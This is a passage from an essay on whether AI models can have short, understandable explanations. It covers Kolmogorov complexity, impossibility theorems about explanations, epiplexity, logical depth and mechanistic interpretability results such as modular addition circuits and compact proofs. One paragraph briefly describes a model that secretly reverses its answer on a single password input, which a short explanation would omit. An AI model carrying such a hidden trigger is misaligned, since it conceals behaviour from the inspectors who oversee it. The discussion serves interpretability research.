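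### Can regulators require explanations?

Rao concludes that no regulation can together achieve unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. If negligible error means no wrong answer on any input, this follows from the gap theorem for any model whose complexity exceeds what a person can understand.

Rao also claims in the proof that the error becomes significant as the model gets more complex, but the cited bound doesn't support this. The bound is the smallest possible difference between two different outputs, which doesn't depend on the model's complexity and may be a single rounding step if the outputs are numbers. The average error over all inputs can also stay tiny. In the example of the million exceptions, adding another million would raise K(f) by about 80 million bits, but "it always answers no" would still be wrong on fewer than one input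 in 10^23.

Rao is right about the more modest point that a rule limiting both an explanation's length and its error may be impossible to satisfy for a given model. Rao therefore recommends that authorities check whether a requirement is feasible before they impose it. Producing an explanation that meets the requirement would show that it is feasible. But by Chaitin's theorem, nobody can prove for a particular model that every explanation of up to, say, a billion bits is too inaccurate, so authorities would have to rely on indirect evidence that a requirement is infeasible.

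Other recommendations in the paper don't depend on an impossibility theorem. Rao suggests allowing less error for riskier uses and giving different explanations for different purposes, since an auditor and a rejected loan applicant need to know different things.

### Coding an answer with the model's probabilities

Suzuki and Wang's theorem concerns four properties: the task is complex, the model performs it well, the explanation is completely faithful, and people can understand it. In a set of slides, they give examples that each lack one of these. A model that answers every question with "I am an AI" has a short and exact explanation, but it is useless. A model whose task is to repeat the user's words does so perfectly and is just as easy to explain, but the task is trivial. The code and weights of a good chatbot explain it exactly, but nobody can understand it by reading them.

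Suzuki and Wang prove that the four can't all hold together by replacing "people can understand it" with "it is short", since people can read and remember only a limited amount. A long, repetitive explanation still counts as short, because a short program could generate it. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the model's probability for every possible output, to any precision. This rules out arbitrary labels such as "model 17".

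Suppose the input is x, the correct output is y, and the model gives y the probability Q(y|x). Someone who has x and the explanation can recover y as follows:

1. Use the explanation to compute the probability of each possible output.
2. Place the outputs side by side on a line from 0 to 1, in alphabetical order, giving each a segment as long as its probability.
3. Read a binary fraction that lies inside one of the segments, and print the output to which that segment belongs.

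Short segments need more digits. A fraction that picks out y takes at most log₂(1/Q(y|x)) + 4 bits, which is the model's log loss on y plus a small constant. If the model gives y a probability of 1/8, for example, the fraction takes at most seven bits. The explanation, the fraction and a fixed decoder together form a program that prints y when given x, so they can't be shorter than K(y|x). If the explanation is ℓ bits long, then

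log₂(1/Q(y|x)) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ K(y|x) − c.

The extra logarithm accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends. Averaging both sides over all inputs and outputs gives the version that Suzuki and Wang emphasise. If the correct outputs are complex on average, either the model's average log loss is high or the explanations are long.

### How long must the explanation be?

For a single input, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the output, because K(y|x) is at most the length of y plus a constant. If a chatbot's answer has 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, the inequality requires at most about 3,000 characters of explanation. The same holds on average, since the average of K(y|x) can't be much more than the average length of an output.

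If the model always gives the same answer to a question, quoting that answer is a completely faithful explanation by Suzuki and Wang's definition, because it determines the probability of every output for that input. Few people who asked for an explanation would accept it. Suzuki and Wang correctly point out that an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as one for any single input, but this only shows that explaining a 14-gigabyte model takes at least about a page.

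The inequality becomes much stronger if one explanation has to cover many inputs at once. The proof works in the same way, with all the inputs as x and all the correct outputs as y. The explanation appears only once, while the log losses add up:

total log loss + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ K(all outputs | all inputs) − c.

This is essentially the two-part description that Shaw and colleagues minimise. In the phone book with a million random seven-digit numbers, K(y|x) is about 23 bits for one subscriber, so the original inequality barely constrains the explanation. But for all subscribers together, K(y|x) is about 23.2 million bits, and an exact explanation of a model that always gives the right number must be about that long. If the model stores only half the numbers and assigns equal probability to every possible number for the rest, its log loss is about 11.6 million bits, and the explanation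 must contain the other 11.6 million.

### Random answers need no long explanation

A model with complex outputs can still have a short explanation. Suppose the task is to produce 1,000 coin flips on request. Almost every correct output has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, and the best possible model has a log loss of 1,000 bits because coin flips are unpredictable. The explanation "all strings of 1,000 bits are equally likely" is short and completely faithful to this model.

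The same coding argument shows what happens in general. Let P be the true probabilities of the outputs for each input, and suppose that a program can compute them. If we use P itself in place of the model, we get

K(y|x) ≤ log₂(1/P(y|x)) + K(P) + c.

The average of log₂(1/P(y|x)) is the entropy, which is the lowest average log loss any model can have. Grünwald and Vitányi say that entropy is roughly expected Kolmogorov complexity. The average of K(y|x) therefore exceeds the best possible log loss by at most K(P) + c. The explanation only has to account for this difference, so the inequality never requires it to be much longer than the shortest description of P, however many inputs we take together. If the task follows a short rule with some randomness, the inequality puts almost no limit on how short the explanation can be.

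Suzuki and Wang anticipate part of this objection. They say that replacing K(y|x) with the entropy would make their inequality useless, and they prove in an appendix that the two can differ by any amount. Their example is a task with only one correct output, a fixed string that no short program can print. The entropy is zero because the output is certain, but a model that predicts the string perfectly can't have an explanation much shorter than the string. This proves that such tasks exist, but not that writing, translation or programming resembles them.

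They also acknowledge that nobody could compute the complexity of a realistic task in practice. If someone wrote a short program that did the task perfectly, they say, the complexity would be low and their theorem would be no obstacle. They hypothesize that this won't happen, because text generation didn't work well before large language models.

We have good reason to expect that exact explanations of knowledgeable models are long, because any exact explanation must contain the random facts that the model can recall. The history is only weak evidence for this, since short programs can exist without anyone being able to find them. The inequality doesn't give the length of any particular model's explanation.

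### What a small error can save

Suzuki and Wang's theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, and they leave approximate ones to future work. Another result in their appendix shows that an approximate explanation can be much shorter than an exact one. They start with a simple rule that gives every possible output a probability, then move a tiny amount of probability from a simple output to an extremely complex one. Any exact description of the new rule must be long, because one can recover the complex output by comparing the two rules. Yet the old rule predicts almost as well. The difference in log loss can be made as small as we like, no matter how much longer the exact description is.

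Suppose a model answers a million yes-or-no questions by following a 1,000-bit rule, except on 10,000 randomly chosen questions, where it gives the opposite answer. There are about 2^80,800 ways to choose the exceptions, so an exact description takes about 81,800 bits, including the rule. An explanation that may be wrong on 1% of the questions can leave out the exceptions and needs only 1,000 bits.

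To find how many bits an explanation needs when it may make an intermediate number of errors, we count the lists of answers for which a single explanation is accurate enough. An explanation that may be wrong on 5,000 questions is accurate enough for about 2^45,400 lists, those that differ from its own in up to 5,000 places. Covering all 2^80,800 possible lists therefore takes at least 2^35,400 explanations, so most of these explanations need at least about 35,400 bits on top of the rule. Rate–distortion theory, Shannon's theory of lossy compression, shows that good codes come close to this limit.

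| Wrong answers allowed | Bits for the exceptions | Total with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80,800 | 81,800 |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 69,400 | 70,400 |
| 5,000 (0.5%) | 35,400 | 36,400 |
| 9,000 (0.9%) | 6,700 | 7,700 |
| 10,000 (1%) | 0 | 1,000 |

The first 1,000 bits make the explanation 99% accurate, and the last 1% takes 80 times as many. Rao's theorem about such diminishing returns applies only to explanations beyond some unspecified length. Since the error is zero from K(f) bits onwards, the theorem may apply only where there is no error left to reduce.

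### Kolmogorov's structure function

At a conference in Tallinn in 1973, Kolmogorov proposed a way to find where the rule in an object ends and the random details begin. It uses two-part descriptions of x, with a set S as the rule. The structure function gives the smallest number of bits needed for the details when the rule may take up to α bits:

h(α) = min { log₂|S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ α }.

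Let x be the model's list of a million answers. While α is too small for the 1,000-bit rule, the smallest set S we can use contains nearly all lists, and picking out x from it takes almost a million bits. Once α is large enough for the rule, S can be the set of all lists that break it in exactly 10,000 places, and h(α) drops to about 80,800. At that point the first part contains all the structure and nothing else, so allowing a longer rule only moves exceptions from the second part to the first, one bit for one bit.

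We can check whether a set S captures all the structure in x by comparing log₂|S| with K(x|S). *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) calls the difference the randomness deficiency. If it is close to zero, x is a typical member of S, and no further pattern could shorten its description. The paper also uses structure functions to study language models, and examines what kind of data would produce a power-law curve, in which each doubling of α shrinks h(α) by the same factor. Such a curve would have no sudden drop, and so no natural place to end the explanation.

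This account assumes that S must be a sensible kind of rule, but Kolmogorov's definition allows any finite set. Consider the set of all million-bit lists that some program of up to 83,000 bits prints within 10^100 steps. This set contains our list and can be described with little more than the three numbers in its definition, so h(α) falls to about 83,000 long before α reaches 1,000. The 1,000-bit rule is now hidden among the details. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) proves that the function is flat for all strings that contain little information about which programs halt, and concludes that two-part descriptions need restrictions. Someone has to decide in advance what counts as a rule, as people do when they use the minimum description length principle in practice.

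### Which errors matter

Average error gives every mistake the same weight, so an explanation with a tiny average error can still omit something important. Suppose a model follows a 1,000-bit rule on 256-bit inputs, but does the opposite when the input is one secret password. An exact explanation needs only about 256 more bits than the rule. Leaving out the password would save those bits and add less than one in 10^77 to the average error, but the password may be the one thing a safety inspector wants to know.

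An explanation can also be exact about one aspect of a model's behaviour and leave out the rest. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts that matter for an application. An exact explanation of the whole phone book program has to be long, but "every answer has seven digits" is short and true for every subscriber.

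## Is a short description one that a person can understand?

An explanation is useless to people who can't finish reading it. In an appendix, Suzuki and Wang estimate how much a person can read. People read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, and the average word has 4.6 letters. At 8 bits per letter, someone reading day and night would read roughly 4 billion bits a year. A model with a billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, has 16 billion bits of weights at 16 bits each. Reading them would take about four years. A 7-billion-parameter model rounded to four bits per weight would take seven.

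The estimate is generous, because English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. A list of weights is far less predictable, so nobody could absorb it as fast as prose. Memory is even more limited. The record for reciting pi that Suzuki and Wang cite is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

These limits rule out the weight file as an explanation. Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, and chess is a good example of why it isn't sufficient.

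### Perfect chess in ten thousand bits

Imagine a table that lists a perfect move for every legal chess position. With more than 10^44 positions, it would not fit on all the world's computers, but a short program could print it, given enough time and memory:

1. List all legal positions, and mark each checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. Mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent.
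3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes, and mark the remaining positions as draws.
4. For each position, print the move that wins fastest, keeps the draw or loses slowest. If several moves are equally good, print the alphabetically first.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts the rules of chess at a few hundred bytes, so the whole program might take ten thousand bits. If coin flips, rather than the alphabetical rule, decided between equally good moves, the table would contain the results of all those flips and would almost certainly have no short description.

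Anyone who plays chess can follow the four steps, but can't learn from them why a particular bishop should move to a particular square. The program's only reason for the move is that no reply leads to a better result for the opponent. To check this, we would have to examine the replies, the answers to those replies, and so on. From the starting position there are 20 first moves, 400 ways to play the first two and 8,902 ways to play the first three.

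Computers have already built such tables for chess positions with up to seven pieces. In one of these positions, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate, and the table lists every move without explaining any of them.

*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) gives a similar example from physics, in which three bodies attract one another. Newton's equations describe their motion completely, but no general formula gives their later positions, so we have to calculate them step by step.

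### The training recipe as a description

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero started from the rules alone and trained a neural network by playing against itself, without searching the whole game. The network had tens of millions of parameters. If we assume 50 million at 16 bits each, the weight file contains 800 million bits.

Suppose the training code takes a million bits and a short seed determines every random choice. If the run repeats exactly, the code and seed together print the weights, so the weight complexity K(θ) is only about a million bits. (AlphaZero trained on thousands of processors at once, and small differences in their timing could change the result. An exact description of the real network might therefore have to record the order in which they finished their work.)

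In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They conclude that such networks are much easier to understand through the code that makes them than through their individual units and connections. They think the same may be true of brains, and that neuroscience should pay more attention to the rules of development and learning.

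One objection is that the 100 lines are not enough to produce the weights, because the network also needs pictures to learn from. ImageNet, a standard collection, has 14 million. Sarkar calculates that one person would need more than 40 years to check its labels, at 30 seconds per picture and eight hours a day. A thousand people would need nearly four years to read the text that trained GPT-3. The code is therefore a short description of the weights only if the training data is given. The objection does not apply to self-play, which uses no outside data.

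Even with self-play, the recipe leaves many questions about the trained network unanswered. To find out whether it misjudges positions with two knights, for example, we would have to run the recipe and test the resulting network. Another seed might produce a network with a different weakness, although the two descriptions would differ by only a few bits.

The training recipe is more useful for explaining why a network turned out as it did, or for predicting what would happen if we trained it towards another goal. Sarkar compares explaining a model without its training data to explaining a river's course from the motion of the water while ignoring the shape of the valley. Lillicrap and Kording are right that an explanation can't leave out the training data, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular move also needs to know how the trained network produced it.

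### Logical depth

The search program and the training recipe are both short, but using either takes an enormous amount of computation, which Kolmogorov complexity does not measure. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of it called logical depth, which is roughly the running time needed to produce an object from a near-shortest description.

Bennett restates the exact definition of logical depth in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps could be compressed by at least s bits. Any explanation in which the object formed quickly therefore contains at least s bits of unnecessary assumptions.

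A string of coin flips is shallow, because its shortest description is the string itself, which is quick to print. A string of zeros is shallow too, since a short loop prints it quickly. The second million digits of pi might be deep. Bennett explains in *Complexity in the Universe* that they look random, and that the only known short program for them has to compute pi and throw away the first million digits. But nobody has ruled out a faster short program.

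The weights of the self-play network are probably deep. Suppose the best quick way to print them is to unpack a compressed file of 500 million bits. The training code can generate that file, so about 499 million of its bits are unnecessary. If every other quick program has as many unnecessary bits, the depth of the weights equals the time the training run takes.

By the same definition, a single perfect chess move is shallow. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so naming one takes five bits, and no program can be much shorter than one that prints the answer. Depth appears only when we consider many positions together. Writing out the perfect moves for a million positions takes about 5 million bits. Given the positions, the search program can produce the same list and is only ten thousand bits long, but it takes an astronomical amount of time.

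Chaitin's number Omega, the probability that a random program eventually stops, is the most extreme example of the gap between a short description and a usable one. Its first 100 binary digits are enough to work out which programs of up to 100 bits stop, although there are more than 10^30 bit strings of those lengths. Working this out requires running all the programs until those that have stopped account for nearly all of Omega. The time required grows faster than any computable function of the program length. Bennett points out that Omega is far more compact than a table of answers, but so inefficient to use that it is shallow and random.

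### What an observer with limited time can learn

The time-bounded complexity Kᵗ(x) takes computation into account by measuring the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. For the self-play weights, Kᵗ(x) is at most about a million bits if t is large enough for the whole training run. If t only allows enough time to unpack a file, the best description we know of is 500 million bits long.

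Time-bounded complexity doesn't measure how hard it is to find the program, so it is low even for the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, which looks like coin flips to anyone without the seed.

Finzi and colleagues therefore define a quantity they call epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It measures how much structure an observer with limited computing time can find in data. Let X be a random source of data, and consider all programs that assign probabilities to its possible outputs within T steps. Choose the program P that minimises

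length of P + average log loss of P on X.

The epiplexity of X is the length of P, and the time-bounded entropy of X is the average log loss. Their sum is the length of a two-part description with a time limit, in which epiplexity measures the rule and time-bounded entropy measures the details.

For n coin flips, the best program assigns every string the same probability, so the epiplexity is a small constant and the entropy is n bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that nearly the same holds for the n-bit output of a secure pseudorandom generator if the observer is limited to polynomial time.

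Epiplexity can be estimated in practice by training networks and calculating how many bits it takes to describe the training, using the method from *Requential Coding*. One experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. The networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict its state 48 steps later. The experiment compared rules 15, 30 and 54, whose programs are almost identical and equally short. The networks mastered rule 15 quickly and made no progress on rule 30, so both rules had low epiplexity. Rule 54 had high epiplexity because the networks kept improving slowly as they learned more of its patterns.

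Finzi and colleagues use the same idea to explain where the information in AlphaZero's weights comes from, given that the rules and the training algorithm are short. They argue that the computation creates this information. An observer with unlimited time could find the best strategy from a short program, but one with limited time needs a much longer description.

The minimum length of the description depends on the time limit. Let X be the moves that the 50-million-parameter network chooses in a large collection of positions. The table uses the sizes assumed above.

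| The observer has time to | Best description we know of | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole training run | Training code and seed | About 1 million bits |
| Run the network, but not train it | Compressed weights | About 500 million bits |
| Think about each position for a few minutes | Rules of thumb, such as "a rook is worth five pawns" | Perhaps thousands of bits, with many wrong predictions |

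If T is large enough to include the training run, the epiplexity of the moves can't be much more than a million bits, because a program that repeats the training and then runs the network predicts the moves as well as anything could. So the self-play run creates epiplexity only for observers who don't have enough compute to repeat it.

Finzi and colleagues saw a similar drop in another experiment with rule 54. As computing time increased, networks at first learned longer descriptions, probably because they recognised more of the moving patterns and their collisions. Beyond a certain point, the best network computed the intermediate rows one by one, and epiplexity fell abruptly. It could then use the simple rule, which is a complete description but takes more computing time to apply.

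Epiplexity measures what a program can learn, which may be quite different from what a person can understand. The 500 million bits in the table would count as structure even if nobody could understand any of them.

### What the reader already knows

The length of an explanation also depends on who reads it. "The knight attacks the king and queen at once" is enough for a chess player, but a beginner first needs to know how the pieces move and why the king must escape. Conditional complexity captures this if we treat the reader's knowledge, r, as given. The shortest explanation of x is then K(x|r) bits long.

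*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to markets, gives an example with simulated prices. A learner that sees only the prices has to discover their structure. If it also gets the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices given that code can fall to almost zero. But the learner still needs enough time to run the code, just as knowing the rules of chess doesn't make someone a grandmaster.

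Knowledge can't shorten an explanation by more than it contains, since

K(x) ≤ K(x|r) + K(r) + c.

If a model's behaviour has a complexity of a billion bits, a short explanation can be exact only for a reader who already has nearly a billion bits of relevant information. The reader may have that information in a reference book. For example, "it names the correct capital of every country" is a short and exact description for anyone with an atlas.

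People adjust their explanations to the listener without thinking about it. In one of Sarkar's examples, an employee who arrives late says that the bus was cancelled, and doesn't need to explain more because the employer already knows about buses. Sarkar also cites research showing that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and that too much information undermines an explanation. An automatic explanation of a model therefore has to fit both the listener's knowledge and the question asked.

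### Which questions can we answer about a model?

Instead of measuring descriptions, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, measured how hard it is to answer specific questions about a model. Their models take a list of yes-or-no features, such as facts about a loan applicant, and output yes or no. They compared three types:

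- Decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees, check one feature at a time and follow a branch for each answer.
- Perceptrons add up a weight for each feature that is present and compare the total with a threshold.
- Layered neural networks pass the features through several layers of units.

In the table, "fast" means that the time needed grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size.

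| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Layered network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse this decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these features guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With these features fixed, how many possible applicants would get a yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

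Nobody knows a fast method for any of the problems labelled NP-complete, Σ₂ᵖ-complete or #P-complete, and most researchers believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, and #P-complete problems harder still.

For a perceptron, it is easy to find the fewest features that must change to flip a decision. We rank the features by how far changing each one would move the total towards the other decision, then change them in that order until the decision flips. Layered networks are harder because even a few layers can represent any logical formula. Finding an input that changes the output can then be as hard as finding values that make an arbitrary formula true, so questions about a network can be very hard to answer even when its description is short.

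Barceló and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the precision of the weights is limited and a plausible but unproven assumption holds.

These results support the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, but "fast" is relative to the size of the model. Suppose a model must compute whether an odd number of 100 features are present. A network can do this with about a hundred units. A decision tree has to check every feature on every path, so it needs 2^100 endpoints. Most of the questions would be easy to answer for this tree in theory, but the tree is too large to write down.

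Some questions about small trees are also hard to answer. Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision is NP-complete even for a single decision tree. Combining trees adds to the difficulty, but *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) reports that for any fixed number of trees, a fast method can find a set of features that guarantees the decision and would no longer do so if any feature were removed. That set may not be the smallest one that guarantees the decision.

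Barceló and colleagues don't present their measure as the definition of interpretability. It describes the worst case, and questions about a typical network may be much easier to answer. The ranking of model types also depends on the question, since counting is easier for decision diagrams than for perceptrons, while finding the smallest reason is harder.

### Is comprehension compression?

In *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity, complexity* (2002), Gregory Chaitin defends the thesis that "comprehension is compression", meaning that understanding something consists of having a short description of it. On this view, a scientific theory is like a program that calculates our observations, and it explains them because it is much shorter than they are. Chaitin (2003) adds that data are incomprehensible if no program substantially smaller than them can calculate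 them.

Many good explanations are short descriptions that a person can understand. Someone who knows how to add and take a remainder doesn't need a table of answers, and the laws of gravity replace long lists of planetary positions.

Coin flips seem to be a counterexample, because no short program prints a particular sequence of a million flips, yet we understand what produced it. The Bactra Review's review of *The Computational Beauty of Nature* objects that Chaitin allows too few kinds of description, and that Kolmogorov's aim was to describe randomness. Allowing theories that give probabilities answers much of this objection. "Each flip is heads or tails with equal probability" then explains the sequence, even though it doesn't determine the flips.

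The claim that compression is enough for understanding is harder to defend. The chess search program compresses its table by a factor of more than 10^40 without explaining the moves. The 66-bit program that finds the smaller of two numbers is short and fast but hardly readable.

The shortest program must itself be incompressible, as Bennett notes, or there would be an even shorter one. By Chaitin's own criterion, the best possible theory would therefore be incomprehensible. Chaitin could reply that a theory's purpose is to make the data comprehensible, and that explanations have to end somewhere. But a person still has to read the theory, and readers benefit from redundancy such as descriptive names, comments and intermediate results. The readable edition of the rewritten Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, has about four times as much code as the compact one.

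A more plausible version of the thesis is that we understand something when we have a description that is short given what we already know, and that we can work through in the time we have. The remark about the knight attacking the king and queen meets this standard because a chess player can confirm it in seconds, while the four-step search program fails to meet it for almost every position.

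## What have researchers found when they tried to write trained networks down as short algorithms?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the algorithms that trained networks carry out. Their most ambitious aim is to replace a long list of weights with a description that a person can read and check. They have come close for a few tiny networks that do arithmetic. For language models, they have explained particular behaviours on particular inputs, and those explanations have large gaps.

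### Addition on a dial

The best-known success is a network that adds modulo 113, one of the tasks on which networks grok. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 weights on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems. Once it could also solve nearly all the rest, they worked out its method by hand.

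The Python expression `(a+b)%113` describes the answers in only 72 bits. But the network contains no such expression, and its weights could produce the same answers by many methods. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know which method it had learned.

The method works like a dial with 113 positions. To add b to a, we start at position a and turn b steps further, and passing the top takes care of the remainder. The network learned five dials of this kind. One step is 14/113 of a full turn on the first, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. On each dial, the calculation goes as follows:

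1. A table of learned numbers converts a and b into points on the dial, given by the cosine and sine of their angles.
2. The middle of the network combines these into the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and a similar one for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, the last step computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which is 1 if c is correct and smaller otherwise.

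The network scores each answer by adding up the results from all five dials. A single dial would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. On the dial with steps of 14/113, an answer that is too high by 8 is 112/113 of a turn away, so its cosine is 0.998. On the dial with steps of 35/113, the same answer gets −0.99. If all five dials count equally, the right answer scores 5 and this wrong one scores 1.4.

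Nanda and colleagues checked the account by replacing or removing parts of the network and measuring its loss on new questions. The losses below use natural logarithms, so random guessing gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas for a single dial | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything from the scores except the five dials | 0.00000007 |
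| Replace the scores with a weighted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Remove what the neurons pass on about the five dials | 5.27 |

The algorithm does slightly better than the network it describes, so most of what it leaves out was noise for this task. But the five cosines account for only 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all questions, and 79 neurons don't fit the formulas well, so the algorithm doesn't reproduce the network's exact probabilities.

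The researchers also used the dial description to watch the algorithm form. They tested the network at earlier stages of training, both with only its five dials and with those dials removed. The dials began to replace memorised answers after about 1,400 passes through the training data. Accuracy on new questions jumped only after about 9,400 passes, as weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers. The 72-bit expression is a shorter description of the answers, but the researchers couldn't have learned any of this from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still treats grokking as the setting where researchers have shown most completely that they can track a mechanism as it forms.

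In later work from 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that transformers learn one of two algorithms for modular addition, according to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024). The first, nicknamed "Clock", is the dial method described above. The second, "Pizza", starts from the midpoint between the points for a and b, and uses the fact that the line from the centre of the dial through this midpoint depends only on the sum. Two networks can therefore give identical answers but need different explanations of how they work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more abstract algorithm that covers such variants.

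The trigonometric method doesn't carry over to most other tasks either. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies how networks learn a wider family of operations, calls the method elegant but specific to modular addition.

### From a network to a program

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to write one small network down as an algorithm. In 2024, Eric Michaud and colleagues automated the whole process for even smaller networks. These were recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time and keep a few numbers as memory.

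Suppose such a network has learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and its memory consists of two numbers. If this pair of numbers is always close to one of two points, we can call the points "even" and "odd". We then record that a 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it. This gives a small table of states, which a search for simple formulas can turn into a line of code.

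Michaud and colleagues' method produced working Python programs for 32 of 62 simple tasks. In those cases, the program replaces the weights entirely. The tests cover only a sample of inputs, so the network and the program may differ on others, such as very long strings. The method also needs the network's memory to settle into a manageable set of states, whereas a language model's intermediate results are thousands of continuously varying numbers.

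### How understanding shortens a proof

Anyone can test the adding network on all 12,769 questions, but some networks have too many possible inputs to test. Understanding such a network's algorithm might allow a shorter proof that it works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* with 151 small transformers. Each had about 8,300 weights and had learned to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

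All these networks use the same method. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, gives each number a weight, and the output is mostly a copy of the number with the largest weight. A number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by 1, so a number that is 5 less than the largest gets about 1/480 as much weight as the largest.

In this work, a proof is a calculation on the weights, plus an argument that its result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. The proof's length is the number of arithmetic steps in the calculation. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with steps and unexplained numbers rounded to powers of two. The last column counts the numbers that someone would still have to look up in the network to describe its behaviour if the assumptions behind the proof were exactly true.

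| Proof | Arithmetic steps | Accuracy guaranteed | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also treat much smaller numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also simplify how attention depends on size | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simpler sequences, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. The third uses the finding that numbers well below the largest get little attention, so the calculation can group them and use the worst case for the group. The fourth approximates the attention weights by a single pattern that depends only on each number's size.

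Using an understanding of how the network works made the second proof about 4 million times shorter than trying every sequence, and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The guarantee covers every possible sequence, whereas explanations are usually tested only on samples. But the description of the network hardly got shorter. The most compact proofs still leave 4,000 to 8,000 numbers unexplained, compared with about 8,300 weights in the original. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" is a short description of what the network does, but proving it requires reading much of the weight file.

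Gross and colleagues left the copying step and the small errors unexplained. They couldn't find a way to verify the copying step with little computation, so they had to multiply out the matrices involved. The small errors made it hard to shorten the proof further. In the table of attention weights, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring the rest does little harm. An even shorter proof would simplify each of the matrices that are multiplied to make this table, but it would have to assume that their errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

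In reality the errors mostly don't build up. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, readable reason for this. It may just be a fact about these particular weights, much as a sequence of coin flips may happen to have equal numbers of heads and tails.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to test explanations found by any method, because a good explanation should lead to both a high guarantee and a short proof. Gross and colleagues tested only single-layer networks without ordinary neurons, and left larger networks to future work.

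### Splitting the weights into parts

Larger networks do many different things, so a single algorithm can't describe them. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights into simpler parts that each do a different job. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the parts that minimise the description length of its behaviour, averaged over the training examples. The parts should add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input.

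The average over examples matters because a long program can have a short explanation for each input. A phone book program has millions of bits, but explaining how it answers one query takes only the lookup code and a single entry. A network that uses a small share of its parts on each input might also have short explanations for individual inputs, even if the full list of its parts is very long.

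*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the method easier to scale by testing the effect of removing parts at random. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a new version to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split each table of weights into subcomponents, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million weights, but each of its subcomponents can be written with only 2,000 numbers.

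A description of all the subcomponents is no shorter than the weights. The method allows more subcomponents than the table has rows or columns, and 1,000 of them already take 2 million numbers, twice as many as the table. Any saving comes from the fact that only a few subcomponents matter for a given input.

To find out which subcomponents matter, the method removes some and checks whether the output changes. Removing all the supposedly unimportant ones together isn't a strict enough test. In the toy network with pairs of redundant units that cancel each other, removing both units in a pair changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output. Testing only the joint removal would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that each unit is unimportant by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combination of removals that does the most damage, and train the subcomponents to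 withstand it. The search can't try every combination, so withstanding it is strong evidence of faithfulness but not proof.

Most of the subcomponents had roles that people could recognise. For example, some tracked the previous word, and others detected phrases such as "it is". Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model chooses between "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets. They also rewrote by hand the part of the weights involved in predicting emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they expected. Their descriptions of the traced behaviours are short, but each covers one behaviour on a selected set of inputs.

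### Training a network to be readable

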